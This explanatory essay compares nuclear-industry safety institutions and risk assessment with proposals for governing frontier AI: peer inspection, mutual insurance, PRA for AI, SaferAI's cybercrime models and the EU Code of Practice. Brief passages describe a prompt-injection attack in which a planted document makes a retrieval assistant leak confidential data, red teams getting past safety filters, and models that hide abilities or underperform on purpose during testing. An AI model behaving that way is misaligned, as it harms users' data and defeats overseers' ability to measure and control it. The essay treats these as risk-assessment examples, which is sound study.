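Peer pressure from INPO helped remove the top executives of the company that owned Peach Bottom, one of the two plants in the Reactor Safety Study. Regulators rarely do this, but the executives left only after the NRC had shut the plant down, in March 1987, on learning that control room operators had been asleep on duty. (Risk analysts, who gave Peach Bottom one of the lowest estimates in the five-plant study of 1990, had no good way to account for such behavior.) INPO had been criticizing the plant's management for years. In January 1988 its president wrote to the owner that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry,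 and the company's chairman and president soon left.

### Why utilities put up with it

*Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's 1994 study based on well over a hundred interviews, gives the reason for peer inspection in its title. An accident at one plant can close the others. Three Mile Island's undamaged Unit 1, which was shut down for refueling at the time of the accident, did not restart until October 1985.

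The utilities also share the cost of accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits how much the industry must pay the public after an accident, has required this since 1975. The owner of a large reactor buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, in yearly installments. With 95 reactors, that adds about $15 billion. Congress would decide how to pay for any damage beyond that.

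Devanney, a pro-nuclear commentator and harsh critic of the NRC, calls this a "suicide pact" and credits it with the creation of INPO. It seems to have been a minor reason, because in 1979 an owner could owe at most $5 million per reactor, and private insurance covered the public's claims from Three Mile Island.

Even today, the shared cost is a weak incentive. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident somewhere in the country that uses up the whole fund. The expected cost is then

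$158 million × 1/1,000 = $158,000 per reactor per year

A 1,000-megawatt plant sells about $320 million of electricity a year at an illustrative price of $40 per megawatt-hour. If the NRC closed it for six months after another company's accident, the lost sales would equal the most it could owe the fund for one accident. A utility has much more reason to fear the closure than the payment to the fund.

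Insurance matters more through the conditions that insurers set. Utilities jointly own Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants and the cost of long shutdowns. It requires them to belong to INPO and charges less for plants with good INPO ratings. Devanney is probably right that a large plant would struggle to get insurance without belonging to INPO, so membership is voluntary mainly in a legal sense.

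Finally, a utility that ignores INPO may have to deal with the NRC. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the NRC's current chair, Ho Nieh, calling INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh has used the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer NRC inspections. That argument is risky if utilities listen to INPO partly because the NRC might otherwise step in.

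### Did INPO make plants safer?

American reactors ran about 60 percent of the time in 1980 and more than 90 percent by the late 2000s. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. These changes are better evidence that the risk fell than the absence of core melts since 1979, because there would have been an 80 percent chance of no melts even if the risk had stayed at the Reactor Safety Study's estimate.

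It is much harder to show that INPO caused the improvement. Every utility joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also added many requirements after Three Mile Island, and owners closed some of the worst plants. Camacho cites a 1998 MIT model in which INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram later found that deregulation and mergers raised reactors' output by about 10 percent, because the new owners kept the profit from running them more.

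How much of the time a plant runs is also an imperfect measure of its safety. In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through about 15 centimeters of steel on top of the reactor vessel, leaving only a lining about a centimeter thick to hold in the cooling water. The owner had persuaded the NRC to let it postpone an inspection by several weeks, and INPO's visiting inspectors had not found the damage either.

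INPO probably helped, since sharing incident reports and checking training directly address causes of the 1979 accident. Its members were also easy to persuade, because most measures that make a reactor safer also make it more profitable. An INPO executive told Camacho that an emergency shutdown costs a plant roughly $10 million.

### The oil industry's version

On April 20, 2010, the BP well under the Deepwater Horizon rig blew out in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven people died, and oil flowed into the sea for almost three months. President Obama's commission on the spill invited INPO officials to speak. Its final report, in January 2011, recommended that the oil industry create a safety institute modeled on INPO, in addition to stronger government regulation. The commission warned against giving the job to the American Petroleum Institute, which writes many of the industry's technical standards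 but also lobbies for the industry.

Two months later the industry founded the Center for Offshore Safety within the American Petroleum Institute. Membership is voluntary, and many smaller operators have stayed out. Accredited auditors check members' safety management systems every three years, and members share incident data, which the center publishes as combined statistics. The center does not announce safety ratings at a meeting of members' chief executives.

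Federal rules require offshore operators to have such audits, and the center accredits the auditors, much as INPO's board accredits training. But the center has little power over a company that performs badly.

Oil companies also had less reason to accept anything stricter. The government stopped deepwater drilling for about five months in 2010, which hurt BP's competitors, but they soon went back to work. The spill cost BP more than $60 billion, and rivals with no stake in the well paid none of it. Oil companies also compete for leases and guard their drilling methods. Most utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies, so they lost nothing by showing a neighboring utility how they trained operators.

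American waters have not had another blowout on that scale, but the government also split up the agency that had regulated drilling and tightened the rules on well design and blowout preventers. This makes the center's contribution even harder to isolate than INPO's.

### Reactor startups and TerraPower

New reactor companies are a recent test of whether INPO can still attract members who did not live through Three Mile Island. In April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a Department of Energy pilot program, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's program for reactor suppliers. Camacho asked the other eight whether they would join, and none refused outright. Oklo hoped to join within the year, three said it was possible but made no commitment, two replied without answering the question, and two did not reply. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit before the company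 knew how the NRC would oversee very small reactors.

In July, TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO as an operating member. The company is building a 345-megawatt sodium-cooled plant in Wyoming and has an NRC construction permit.

Incentives explain much of the difference. TerraPower is applying for its license under older NRC rules that include the training requirement, so it needs something like INPO's accreditation. Its reactor is also large enough for Price-Anderson's shared payments, which apply only to reactors above 100 megawatts of electricity. Most of the pilot companies plan smaller reactors, and the Department of Energy can authorize their first ones without an NRC license. They also compete for investors and have designs to protect, so INPO has offered nondisclosure agreements.

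One company's decision is weak evidence, and others may join as they get closer to selling electricity. But reactors are starting up faster than these arrangements are being made. Five designs have achieved a sustained chain reaction since June, according to POWER's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026). In January, INPO had not decided what to do about reactors that the Department of Energy authorizes. An accident at any of them would frighten the public as much as one at a member's plant.

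### The Frontier Model Forum

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws eight lessons for AI from industry safety programs, four from aviation and four from nuclear power. It concludes that such programs can play an important part in governing frontier AI because they use the companies' own expertise. It makes five recommendations to AI industry groups and two to national regulators.

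Aviation is a good example of how to get people to report mistakes. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation, the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty. The regulator can still ground planes, just as the nuclear regulator can shut down reactors.

The closest thing to INPO in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes technical guidance and funds safety research, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. It therefore does some of what INPO does with incident reports, but it does not carry out inspections. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Mark Thomas, 2026), also included in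 the table, proposes a body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms.

| | INPO | Center for Offshore Safety | Frontier Model Forum | Thomas's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Every US nuclear utility | Offshore companies that choose to join | AI companies that choose to join | All US frontier developers, by law |
| Board | Utility chief executives | Industry executives | Member companies | Majority from outside the industry |
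| Inspections | Peer teams, about every two years | Accredited auditors, every three years | None | Audits by its own staff, and tests before a model's release |
| Pressure on a poor performer | Ratings read to peers; higher premiums | Little | Little | Extra testing or monitoring; fines and suspensions from the government |
| Regulator behind it | NRC | Offshore safety bureau | No US licensing agency | New agency in the Commerce Department |

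AI companies have some reason to worry about one another's mistakes. Thomas recounts that after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government later lifted both restrictions. But a lab gains less than a utility from being careful. A utility that avoids an emergency shutdown sells more electricity, while a lab that delays a model to fix a fault may lose customers to a faster rival.

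Peer inspection would also mean letting a competitor's engineers examine unreleased models. Independent assessors, such as those OpenAI has started to bring in, are more practical, though they know less about how a frontier lab works from day to day.

### A regulator on the model of finance

In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The companies modeled it on FINRA and at first wanted federal oversight, but a White House order to arrange that oversight did not win enough support inside the administration (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

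The body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, adds that the organizers have not decided whether the body should test models itself. They do not expect Meta or many developers of open models to be in the first round of evaluations. Some people in the industry fear that the founders will write standards that keep competitors out.

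Without government supervision, this body would lack what makes FINRA effective. A brokerage firm cannot leave FINRA and keep selling securities to the public, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can change FINRA's rules. The planned AI body would be closer to INPO without the NRC. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, argues from the history of finance that self-regulators can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

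Thomas would restore the missing parts by law. Any company with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ computing operations would have to join the body. A federal agency would control that threshold, because existing members would be tempted to set it in their own favor. Independent board members would outnumber industry members by two or three. If the body failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, the agency could write one. A levy on computing power would pay for staff, including engineers paid about $1 million a year each.

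The threat of a government rule is a sensible substitute for the fear that drove the utilities in 1979. But the plan needs Congress to act, and Thomas concedes that the president could control the supervising agency by replacing its leaders. The plan also raises a constitutional question, because courts do not let a private body make binding rules without government approval. INPO avoids this question because its standards are not law. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) introduces a law professor's paper on the problem.

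Financial self-regulation has also missed serious dangers. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering his fraud, which he ran through an advisory business outside their authority. An AI regulator that examined only released models could similarly miss dangers in models that companies use internally, so Thomas includes those models too.

### Making AI companies insure each other

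Other proposals borrow from Price-Anderson. Trout, Kvist and Dattani, who work for an AI insurance company, propose in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026) that frontier developers own a joint insurer that would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. A plan described on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make the developers share liability for a disaster. This would leave more money for victims, since a single developer cannot pay out more than it owns, and would give each developer a reason to watch the others.

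Sharing the cost of accidents would be a stronger incentive in AI than in nuclear power because AI has so few companies. The owner of one reactor pays about 1 percent of the shared cost of an accident, while each of five AI developers would pay 20 percent. But having so few companies also makes discipline harder. An insurer that expels one of its five members loses a fifth of its income, and the expelled company may go on training models unless the law requires insurance.

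Reddy, in a blog post on nuclear insurance and AI, identifies two further obstacles. Harm is harder to trace to an AI model than to a reactor, particularly if several people acted on the model's output. Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes to use in setting premiums, and the systems change quickly. Nuclear insurers had few accidents on record too, but reactor designs were stable and had known ways of failing. An AI insurer would have to work out how a disaster might happen before it could charge one company more than another.

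## Probabilistic risk assessment of AI systems

Anybody who wants to insure, license or limit a dangerous AI model needs some idea of how it might cause a disaster and how likely that is. In 2025, several research groups tried to work this out using methods from reactor safety. One group adapted the whole method of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), and another estimated how much AI could add to the cost of particular crimes.

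### From a model's abilities to a risk score

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment describe a procedure called "PRA for AI" and a spreadsheet that leads assessors through it. They describe an early version that was still in its first user tests.

A reactor analyst can start with a list of pumps and valves, but a neural network has no such parts, so assessors examine what Wisakanto and colleagues call the AI system's "aspects": its capabilities (such as planning), its knowledge of dangerous subjects, its affordances (the tools and access it has, such as an internet connection) and the areas of life where it could do harm. Assessors imagine each aspect at the highest level it could plausibly reach, hold everything else fixed and ask what new harm would become possible. Deeper assessments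 also examine pairs of aspects, since knowledge of hacking, for example, may do little harm until somebody gives the system privileged access to a network.

A reactor endangers people when something in it fails, but an AI model can also endanger them by doing a harmful task well. Assessors have to consider both kinds of hazard. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to cause the larger harms, and ordinary measures such as accuracy don't detect this danger. Competence and incompetence can also combine, as when a system plans skillfully but misunderstands the side effects of its plan.

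Assessors then trace a path from each hazard to a harm. Suppose a company's AI assistant answers questions using a library of documents and adds new documents to it by itself. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions. Weeks later, the assistant retrieves it while answering a routine question, follows the instructions and sends confidential data to the attacker. Assessors can trace such a path forward from the assistant's abilities, as in an event tree, or backward from the leak, as in a fault tree. They also consider what could increase the harm along the way, such as many companies using the same assistant.

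To estimate how likely a path is, they break it into steps and multiply. In the simplest version,

chance of harm = (chance that the capability exists) × (chance that somebody misuses it, if it exists) × (chance that harm follows, if somebody does)

In a hypothetical case, a model certainly has a dangerous capability, and there is a 10 percent chance that criminals try to misuse it within a year. A red team got past the model's safety filter in 30 percent of attempts, so assessors put the chance of successful misuse at 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. If a tenth of successful misuses cause serious harm, the chance of serious harm within the year is 0.003, or about 1 in 300. But criminals who can try ten times will almost certainly get past the filter at least once, which raises the chance of serious harm to about 1 in 100.

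Assessors don't record either figure exactly. They choose a band of likelihood, usually a factor of ten wide, and a level of severity. A table then converts the pair into a risk score from 0 to 9. This is part of it:

| Chance during the period assessed | 20 or more deaths | 700 or more | 40,000 or more | 3.5 million or more | 500 million or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 or higher | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
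| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Both answers in the example fall in the second row, so the doubt about repeated attempts doesn't affect the score. Wisakanto and colleagues chose wide bands for this reason, since nobody can defend an exact probability for something that has never happened. The scores also follow expected deaths fairly well. The three 6s in the table correspond to 40, 35 and 50 expected deaths at the bottom of their ranges, but the first corresponds to 35,000 at the top of its range. A safeguard that removed two-thirds of a risk might therefore leave its score unchanged.

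For every scenario, assessors must write down their assumptions, the quality of their evidence and how much the result would change if a key assumption were wrong. Team members make their estimates separately and then compare the reasoning behind any large differences. If they still disagree, they report the highest estimate that any of them can justify.

### What remains of the nuclear method

Wisakanto and colleagues keep Kaplan and Garrick's three questions, event and fault trees, and structured expert judgment from reactor risk assessment. They drop the measured failure rates of parts, which gave reactor analysts most of their numbers. They also prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one, so they aim for breadth over precision.

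Reactor analysts add up the frequencies of all the sequences that damage the core, while the AI report card shows the highest score that any scenario received. Suppose assessors find ten separate scenarios, each with a 1-in-2,000 chance of killing 700 people. Each scores 4, so the report card shows a 4. The chance that at least one of them happens is about 1 in 200, which would score 5. A careful reader could notice the problem because the spreadsheet also counts the scenarios in each cell, but someone comparing the headline score with a fixed limit would not.

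The method also lacks a consensus standard and outside reviewers to check assessments against it. Two teams could assess the same model and disagree as widely as the analysts of the twin reactors at Callaway and Wolf Creek did, though the written assumptions would at least help them find out why. For now, the procedure is more useful for finding dangers that a developer has overlooked than for showing that a model is safe enough.

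### Why scenarios and numbers belong together

Touzet and colleagues argued in December 2025 that AI researchers had been doing the two halves of risk assessment separately. Some wrote scenarios without estimating their likelihood, which doesn't help anyone decide which danger to deal with first. Others measured what models could do and treated the score as the risk. A score on a hacking test doesn't show how many criminals will use the model, whom they will attack or how much a successful attack will cost.

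Estimating probabilities also requires scenarios, because the chance that several events all happen depends on how they are connected, and only a scenario shows the connections. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages. An analyst who treats each message as an independent trial will underestimate the risk, because attackers use what they learned from their first 100 failures to write the 101st message.

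Their other main argument comes from comparing five industries, all of which combine probabilities with fixed requirements. Banks, for example, calculate "value at risk". A portfolio with a one-day value at risk of $1 million, at 95 percent confidence, should lose no more than that on 95 days out of 100. The figure doesn't show how large the losses could be on the other five days, so supervisors also require banks to show that they could survive a severe recession, however unlikely.

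Touzet and colleagues conclude that AI needs fixed requirements too, and that the chance of some harms "must be zero". Since nobody can prove this of today's models, they call for research into AI that developers can prove safe. The industries they studied don't support such a strong demand. A reactor that passes its design-basis analysis can survive the listed accidents under the stated assumptions, but the chance of a meltdown is still above zero. Fixed requirements of this more modest kind are already possible for AI. For example, a developer can be required to keep a model off the internet during training without having to prove anything about how the model works internally.

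### SaferAI's cybercrime models

Most of Touzet's co-authors work at SaferAI, a research organization that has also built the most detailed quantitative models of AI risk published so far. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, explain the method. For each type of attack, analysts estimate four numbers and multiply them:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

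Researchers first estimate each number for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI, using police statistics, security companies' reports and past cases. Then they estimate how AI of a given ability would change each number.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable governments. They divided each attack into steps, using a standard list of 14 hacking tactics. An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so they calculated its chance of success by multiplying together the chances that each step would work if the previous one had.

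The researchers measured AI's hacking ability with two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team had taken. BountyBench consists of 40 real software flaws from programs that pay people to find them. They described a task to an expert and asked how the numbers in the risk model would change if attackers had an AI that could solve that task and all easier ones.

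The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. Each gave estimates for one type of attack, ransomware against smaller companies, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment. This required about 50 estimates per person, each with a range and an explanation. The experts then discussed their differences and estimated again, much as the NRC's panels had revised their judgments for NUREG-1150. The process was too slow to repeat for the other eight types of attack, so the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

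In seven of the nine models, the AI of October 2025 increased the expected loss, most of all for phishing by amateurs. An AI that could solve every task in the benchmarks increased the expected loss much further. None of the four numbers was consistently the main cause of the increases, and attempts per attacker was never the main cause.

These results are weak evidence about any particular crime. Where both groups estimated the same attack, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower, and the increase in total risk calculated from the human experts' estimates could be more than ten times as large. The phishing finding comes from simulated experts reasoning from benchmarks that don't test phishing. In the models of espionage and of ransomware against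 large companies, AI *reduced* the expected loss. The simulated experts thought that the AI of the time would slow skilled attackers down, but their ranges were also too narrow, which lowered the averages and can make an increase in risk look like a decrease.

The human experts had trouble too. One gave a figure for attacks with AI that was a third of the figure for attacks without it, apparently having overlooked the second number. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact results. They published the results so that other experts could identify the estimates they disagree with, which is hard when a report describes a risk only as "significant".

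*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) defends relying on experts by noting that the NRC does too. But the NRC's experts had more evidence, because laboratories had melted real fuel. The nearest equivalent for AI is an uplift study, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with and without AI. Such studies are expensive, and nobody can run a realistic one with government spies as participants.

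AI companies' safety policies have mostly used simpler if-then rules, which require certain safeguards if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. These rules don't measure how much risk the safeguards remove. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) instead proposes using Bayesian networks to decide when a cyber risk has become too high. These networks are diagrams that show which quantities depend on which, with probabilities attached. SaferAI's models also use them.

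### A worked example

*All the numbers in this example are illustrative.* Ten criminal groups each attempt two large attacks a year. Five percent succeed, and each success costs the victims $50 million. The expected loss is

10 × 2 × 0.05 × $50 million = $50 million per year

With AI, some new groups join in, each group works faster, and more attacks succeed:

15 × 3 × 0.08 × $50 million = $180 million per year

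The loss is 3.6 times as high, although no single number rose by more than 60 percent. The change in the success rate could come from small improvements to each step of an attack. If an attack has five steps and each works 55 percent of the time, the whole attack succeeds 5 percent of the time. If AI raises each step's success rate to 60 percent, the whole attack succeeds almost 8 percent of the time.

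The analyst can only estimate these inputs. Suppose the analyst is 90 percent sure that the number of groups and the number of attempts are each within a factor of 1.5 of the estimate, and that the success rate and the damage are each within a factor of two. The table shows the results if errors in the four inputs are independent, and if they are completely linked, so that an analyst who underestimates one input underestimates them all.

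| Case | Expected loss per year | 90 percent range | Chance that AI made things worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $50 million | treated as known | |
| AI, exact inputs | $180 million | none | certain |
| AI, uncertain inputs, independent errors | $230 million | $58 million to $560 million | 97 percent |
| AI, uncertain inputs, linked errors | $440 million | $20 million to $1.6 billion | 83 percent |

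*The uncertain cases assume lognormal distributions, which are skewed toward high values, centered on the estimates above.*

Uncertainty raises the expected loss because doubling an estimate adds more dollars than halving it removes. This effect is much stronger when errors are linked, which is quite likely in practice because an expert who underestimates AI will probably do so in every answer. Murray and colleagues allow for this by drawing all the inputs for each simulated trial from the same expert. Mixing different experts' answers within a trial would produce a range that was too narrow.

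The attacks can also be linked. Fifteen groups making three attempts each is 45 attacks a year, of which 3.6 succeed on average. Suppose instead that all the groups depend on the same AI and the same kind of software flaw. In 8 years out of 100 the AI finds such a flaw and every attack works, and in the other years none do. This is common-cause failure again. The expected loss is still $180 million a year, but it now comes as a $2.25 billion loss about once in 12 years. An insurer with $1 billion in reserves could cover the average annual loss but not the $2.25 billion one.

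### Five objections

Critics of such estimates can argue that people should rely on a probability only if they can check it against experience or build it up from parts they have tested, and that they can do neither with advanced AI. Defenders can fairly reply that people use estimates for different purposes, and that ranking dangers takes less evidence than proving compliance with a limit. How far people can trust the estimates even for ranking depends on five narrower objections.

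The most obvious objection to probabilistic risk assessment of AI is that there is no record of catastrophic AI failures to count. An analyst can't make up for this by studying components, because a neural network has none with failure rates of their own. Apostolakis answered for reactors that decisions have to be made anyway, and that an open estimate is better than a hidden one. For cybercrime, analysts also have a good deal of data on attacks without AI, so they have to guess only how much AI changes the risk, and they can later check their guesses against actual losses. The reply is much weaker for a scenario in which people lose control of an AI, because analysts have to guess every step.

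Unlisted scenarios are also a bigger problem for AI than they were for reactors, because a general-purpose model has no fixed set of uses. The aspects in PRA for AI make the search for scenarios more systematic but can't make it complete. SaferAI's method has particular difficulty with new crimes because it multiplies a baseline, so its estimate for a crime nobody commits today is zero. If the estimated risk from the listed scenarios alone exceeds a limit, the model fails regardless of what the analysts left out. An estimate below the limit can't show that the model is safe, because the unlisted scenarios could add enough risk to exceed it.

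Adversaries cause a different problem, because they choose their methods after seeing the defenses. Suppose the 45 attacks in the example are split evenly between two equally good methods, and a new safeguard blocks one of them completely. An analyst who holds the split fixed will predict that losses fall from $180 million to $90 million, but if the criminals all switch to the other method, losses don't fall at all. Analysts can model such choices, and SaferAI's models let an attacker choose among techniques within a step. Those models don't include defenders who respond to AI with better defenses, which would lower the estimated losses. The average behavior of thousands of ordinary criminals is predictable enough for insurers to sell policies against it, but past averages are of little use for predicting what one determined government will do, or an AI that is looking for a way around its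 safeguards.

Risk estimates also depend on tests, and a model may behave differently when it is being tested. If it hides an ability, estimates based on its score will be too low. SaferAI partly avoids this problem by also calculating the risk from an AI that solves every task, which gives analysts a pessimistic case that doesn't depend on any model's score. This works for estimating what a criminal could do with a capable tool, but it doesn't show whether a model would misbehave by its own choice. Touzet and colleagues accept that risk modeling could become less effective if models routinely underperform on purpose. An analyst who suspects this should treat test scores as a minimum estimate of a model's ability.

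Finally, AI changes faster than people can assess it. Reactor analysts had an easier task, since the plant they studied would look much the same 20 years later. In May 2024 a leading AI model solved 12.5 percent of the Cybench benchmark, and by the fall of 2025 another solved more than half. A round of expert interviews takes weeks or months, so the results may describe an obsolete model. SaferAI has experts estimate the risk at several levels of ability in advance, so an analyst only has to look up a new model's score. This stops working once models solve the whole benchmark, because the scale has no higher levels. The method also assumes that criminals and their victims will keep behaving as they did when the experts gave their estimates.

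The objections are strongest when a single total risk estimate is used to approve a model. Critics of reactor PRA also had their best arguments against relying on a single total. The objections are weaker when the method is used to compare two safeguards against the same crime, because many of the doubtful inputs affect both estimates equally.

### The Navy's alternative

The US Navy certifies its submarines without using probabilities. It created the SUBSAFE program after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. The program aims only to keep water out of the hull and to make sure that a flooded submarine can get back to the surface.

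SUBSAFE depends on what the Navy calls "objective quality evidence", meaning facts about a part or a piece of work that somebody has observed, measured or tested and that others can verify. For example, an inspector might want test results showing that a section of hull withstands the pressure at a given depth, and records that trace the steel back to its source. Touzet and colleagues explain that a probabilistic estimate doesn't qualify because nobody can verify it. Without this evidence, the Navy won't certify the work, no matter who did it or how well. Separate groups are responsible for design, materials, and building and testing, so that each can check the others.

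Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 20 more by now. It has lost only one since then, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which had not received SUBSAFE certification. Submarines improved in other ways over the same period, so the SUBSAFE program isn't responsible for the whole decline, but its record shows that an organization can manage a deadly technology well without calculating the probability of disaster.

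Engineers still use probabilities for new submarine hazards that lack such evidence. One group estimated the chance of fires in lithium-ion batteries, which helped designers see where to improve the design. Certification like the Navy's would still require tests.

AI developers could apply the same rule to the sandboxes and emergency stops around a model, since outsiders can verify that these work. Developers would then be unable to excuse a failed test by estimating that an accident is unlikely.

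The Navy's rule would be much harder to apply to the model itself. A hull has one main function, and engineers know what pressures it must withstand. Nobody can list everything people will ask a general-purpose model to do, or verify that it will never help an attacker. If regulators required objective quality evidence that a model would never do so, they could not approve any highly capable model for public release. The Navy can keep a submarine in port until it has the evidence. Governments unwilling to hold back AI models in the same way will have to rely partly on estimates, and they should require developers to publish the scenarios and assumptions behind them.

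## Reactor rules as a model for AI standards and law

When people propose to regulate AI like nuclear technology, some have power plants in mind and others have bombs. The rules for the two differ because they address different problems. A power company doesn't want an accident, so its regulator mainly has to make sure that it has thought hard enough about how one could happen. A country that has signed an arms control treaty may want to cheat, so inspectors have to look for anything it is hiding. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) works on both. Countries that have agreed not to have nuclear weapons must let IAEA inspectors account for their uranium and plutonium, but the agency's reactor safety standards are mostly advice.

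### What researchers have taken from nuclear history

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web and left out works that mentioned the analogy without seriously examining a nuclear case or theory.

Most of the review concerns weapons and international politics. Some researchers study the 1940s, when the United States proposed international control of atomic energy and the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. Others apply deterrence theory to rivalry over AI, or propose treaties and an "IAEA for AI". Many of them doubt that inspectors could monitor software as they monitor uranium, so several propose controlling advanced chips instead.

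A newer group of works looks at power plants, usually alongside aviation, medicines or finance. These works recommend that regulators set risk thresholds in advance and require developers to show that their risks are below those thresholds. Several propose a single oversight body with deep technical expertise. One proposal would have private auditors check a company's management and security, while public officials test the most dangerous models themselves. Hatz finds this group "quite optimistic" that AI regulators can adapt proven methods.

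Critics of the analogy say that AI and nuclear technology are too different to compare. Hatz replies that a comparison can still be useful because it supplies concepts and warnings from past mistakes, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This defense suits historians better than lawmakers. If a nuclear policy that would fail for AI also counts as a useful lesson, almost nothing could show that the analogy is unhelpful. A lawmaker who wants to copy a nuclear licensing rule still needs AI to resemble a reactor in the ways that make licensing work.

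### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's rules for frontier AI resemble reactor regulation more closely than any others in force. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine them. The Act gives little detail, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice with comments from about 1,000 participants. The Commission published it in July 2025. The Code has roughly the same standing as NRC guidance, because a developer may comply with the Act in another way if it can persuade the regulator. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, but Meta refused.

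Developers who sign must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and large-scale manipulation of people. For each danger, they first model the risk, using methods at least as good as the state of the art, and then estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. The estimate can be a probability distribution or a qualitative rating such as "moderate".

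Next, the developer sets acceptance criteria. It divides each danger into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, and explains which safeguards would make the risk acceptable at each tier. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level, so that the developer has planned for greater danger. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must act, for example by adding safeguards, restricting the model or keeping it off the market.

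The developer must also leave a safety margin. Suppose a company decides that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can complete half the tasks in a test of weapons knowledge, and its new model completes 38 percent. *The figures are illustrative.* Users of the previous model found ways to raise its score by 8 points in the year after release, and outside testers got 6 points more out of it than the company had. With both allowances, the new model's score is

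38 + 8 + 6 = 52 percent

so the company should add the safeguards now. Reactor designers calculate the effect of their pessimistic assumptions from physics. An AI company can only extrapolate from earlier models, and the Code lists the uncertainties that the margin should cover without fixing its size. A rival with the same test results could allow 5 points and release its model without the safeguards.

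| | American power reactor | Frontier model under the EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what risk is acceptable? | The NRC, though applicants under Part 53 propose their own target | The developer, which must justify its choice |
| How does the owner analyze accidents? | Fixed accidents, usually with a probabilistic risk assessment | Scenarios, tests and an estimate in numbers or words |
| Who checks the analysis? | NRC staff and peer reviewers | Outside evaluators, with some exceptions, and the Commission's AI Office |
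| Does the owner need permission to start? | Yes | No, but it must send the AI Office a report |

Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compared AI with nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines. In those four industries, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, weighing it against the benefits, and inspectors visit regularly. AI regulation relied mainly on companies governing themselves. The Code has moved Europe part of the way toward the other industries' approach. A developer still proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it has to defend them to an official who can impose a fine.

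American states have required less. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that state and foreign rules were converging on four measures, including a written safety framework, and that the state bills that passed were mostly modest and mirrored what companies already did. California, New York and Illinois now have such laws. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complains in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no American law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. ARI also accuses each of the three leading developers of retreating from its own commitments or working around them. If a law only requires a company to publish its safety plan, the company has a reason to promise less in it.

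### Who writes the standards

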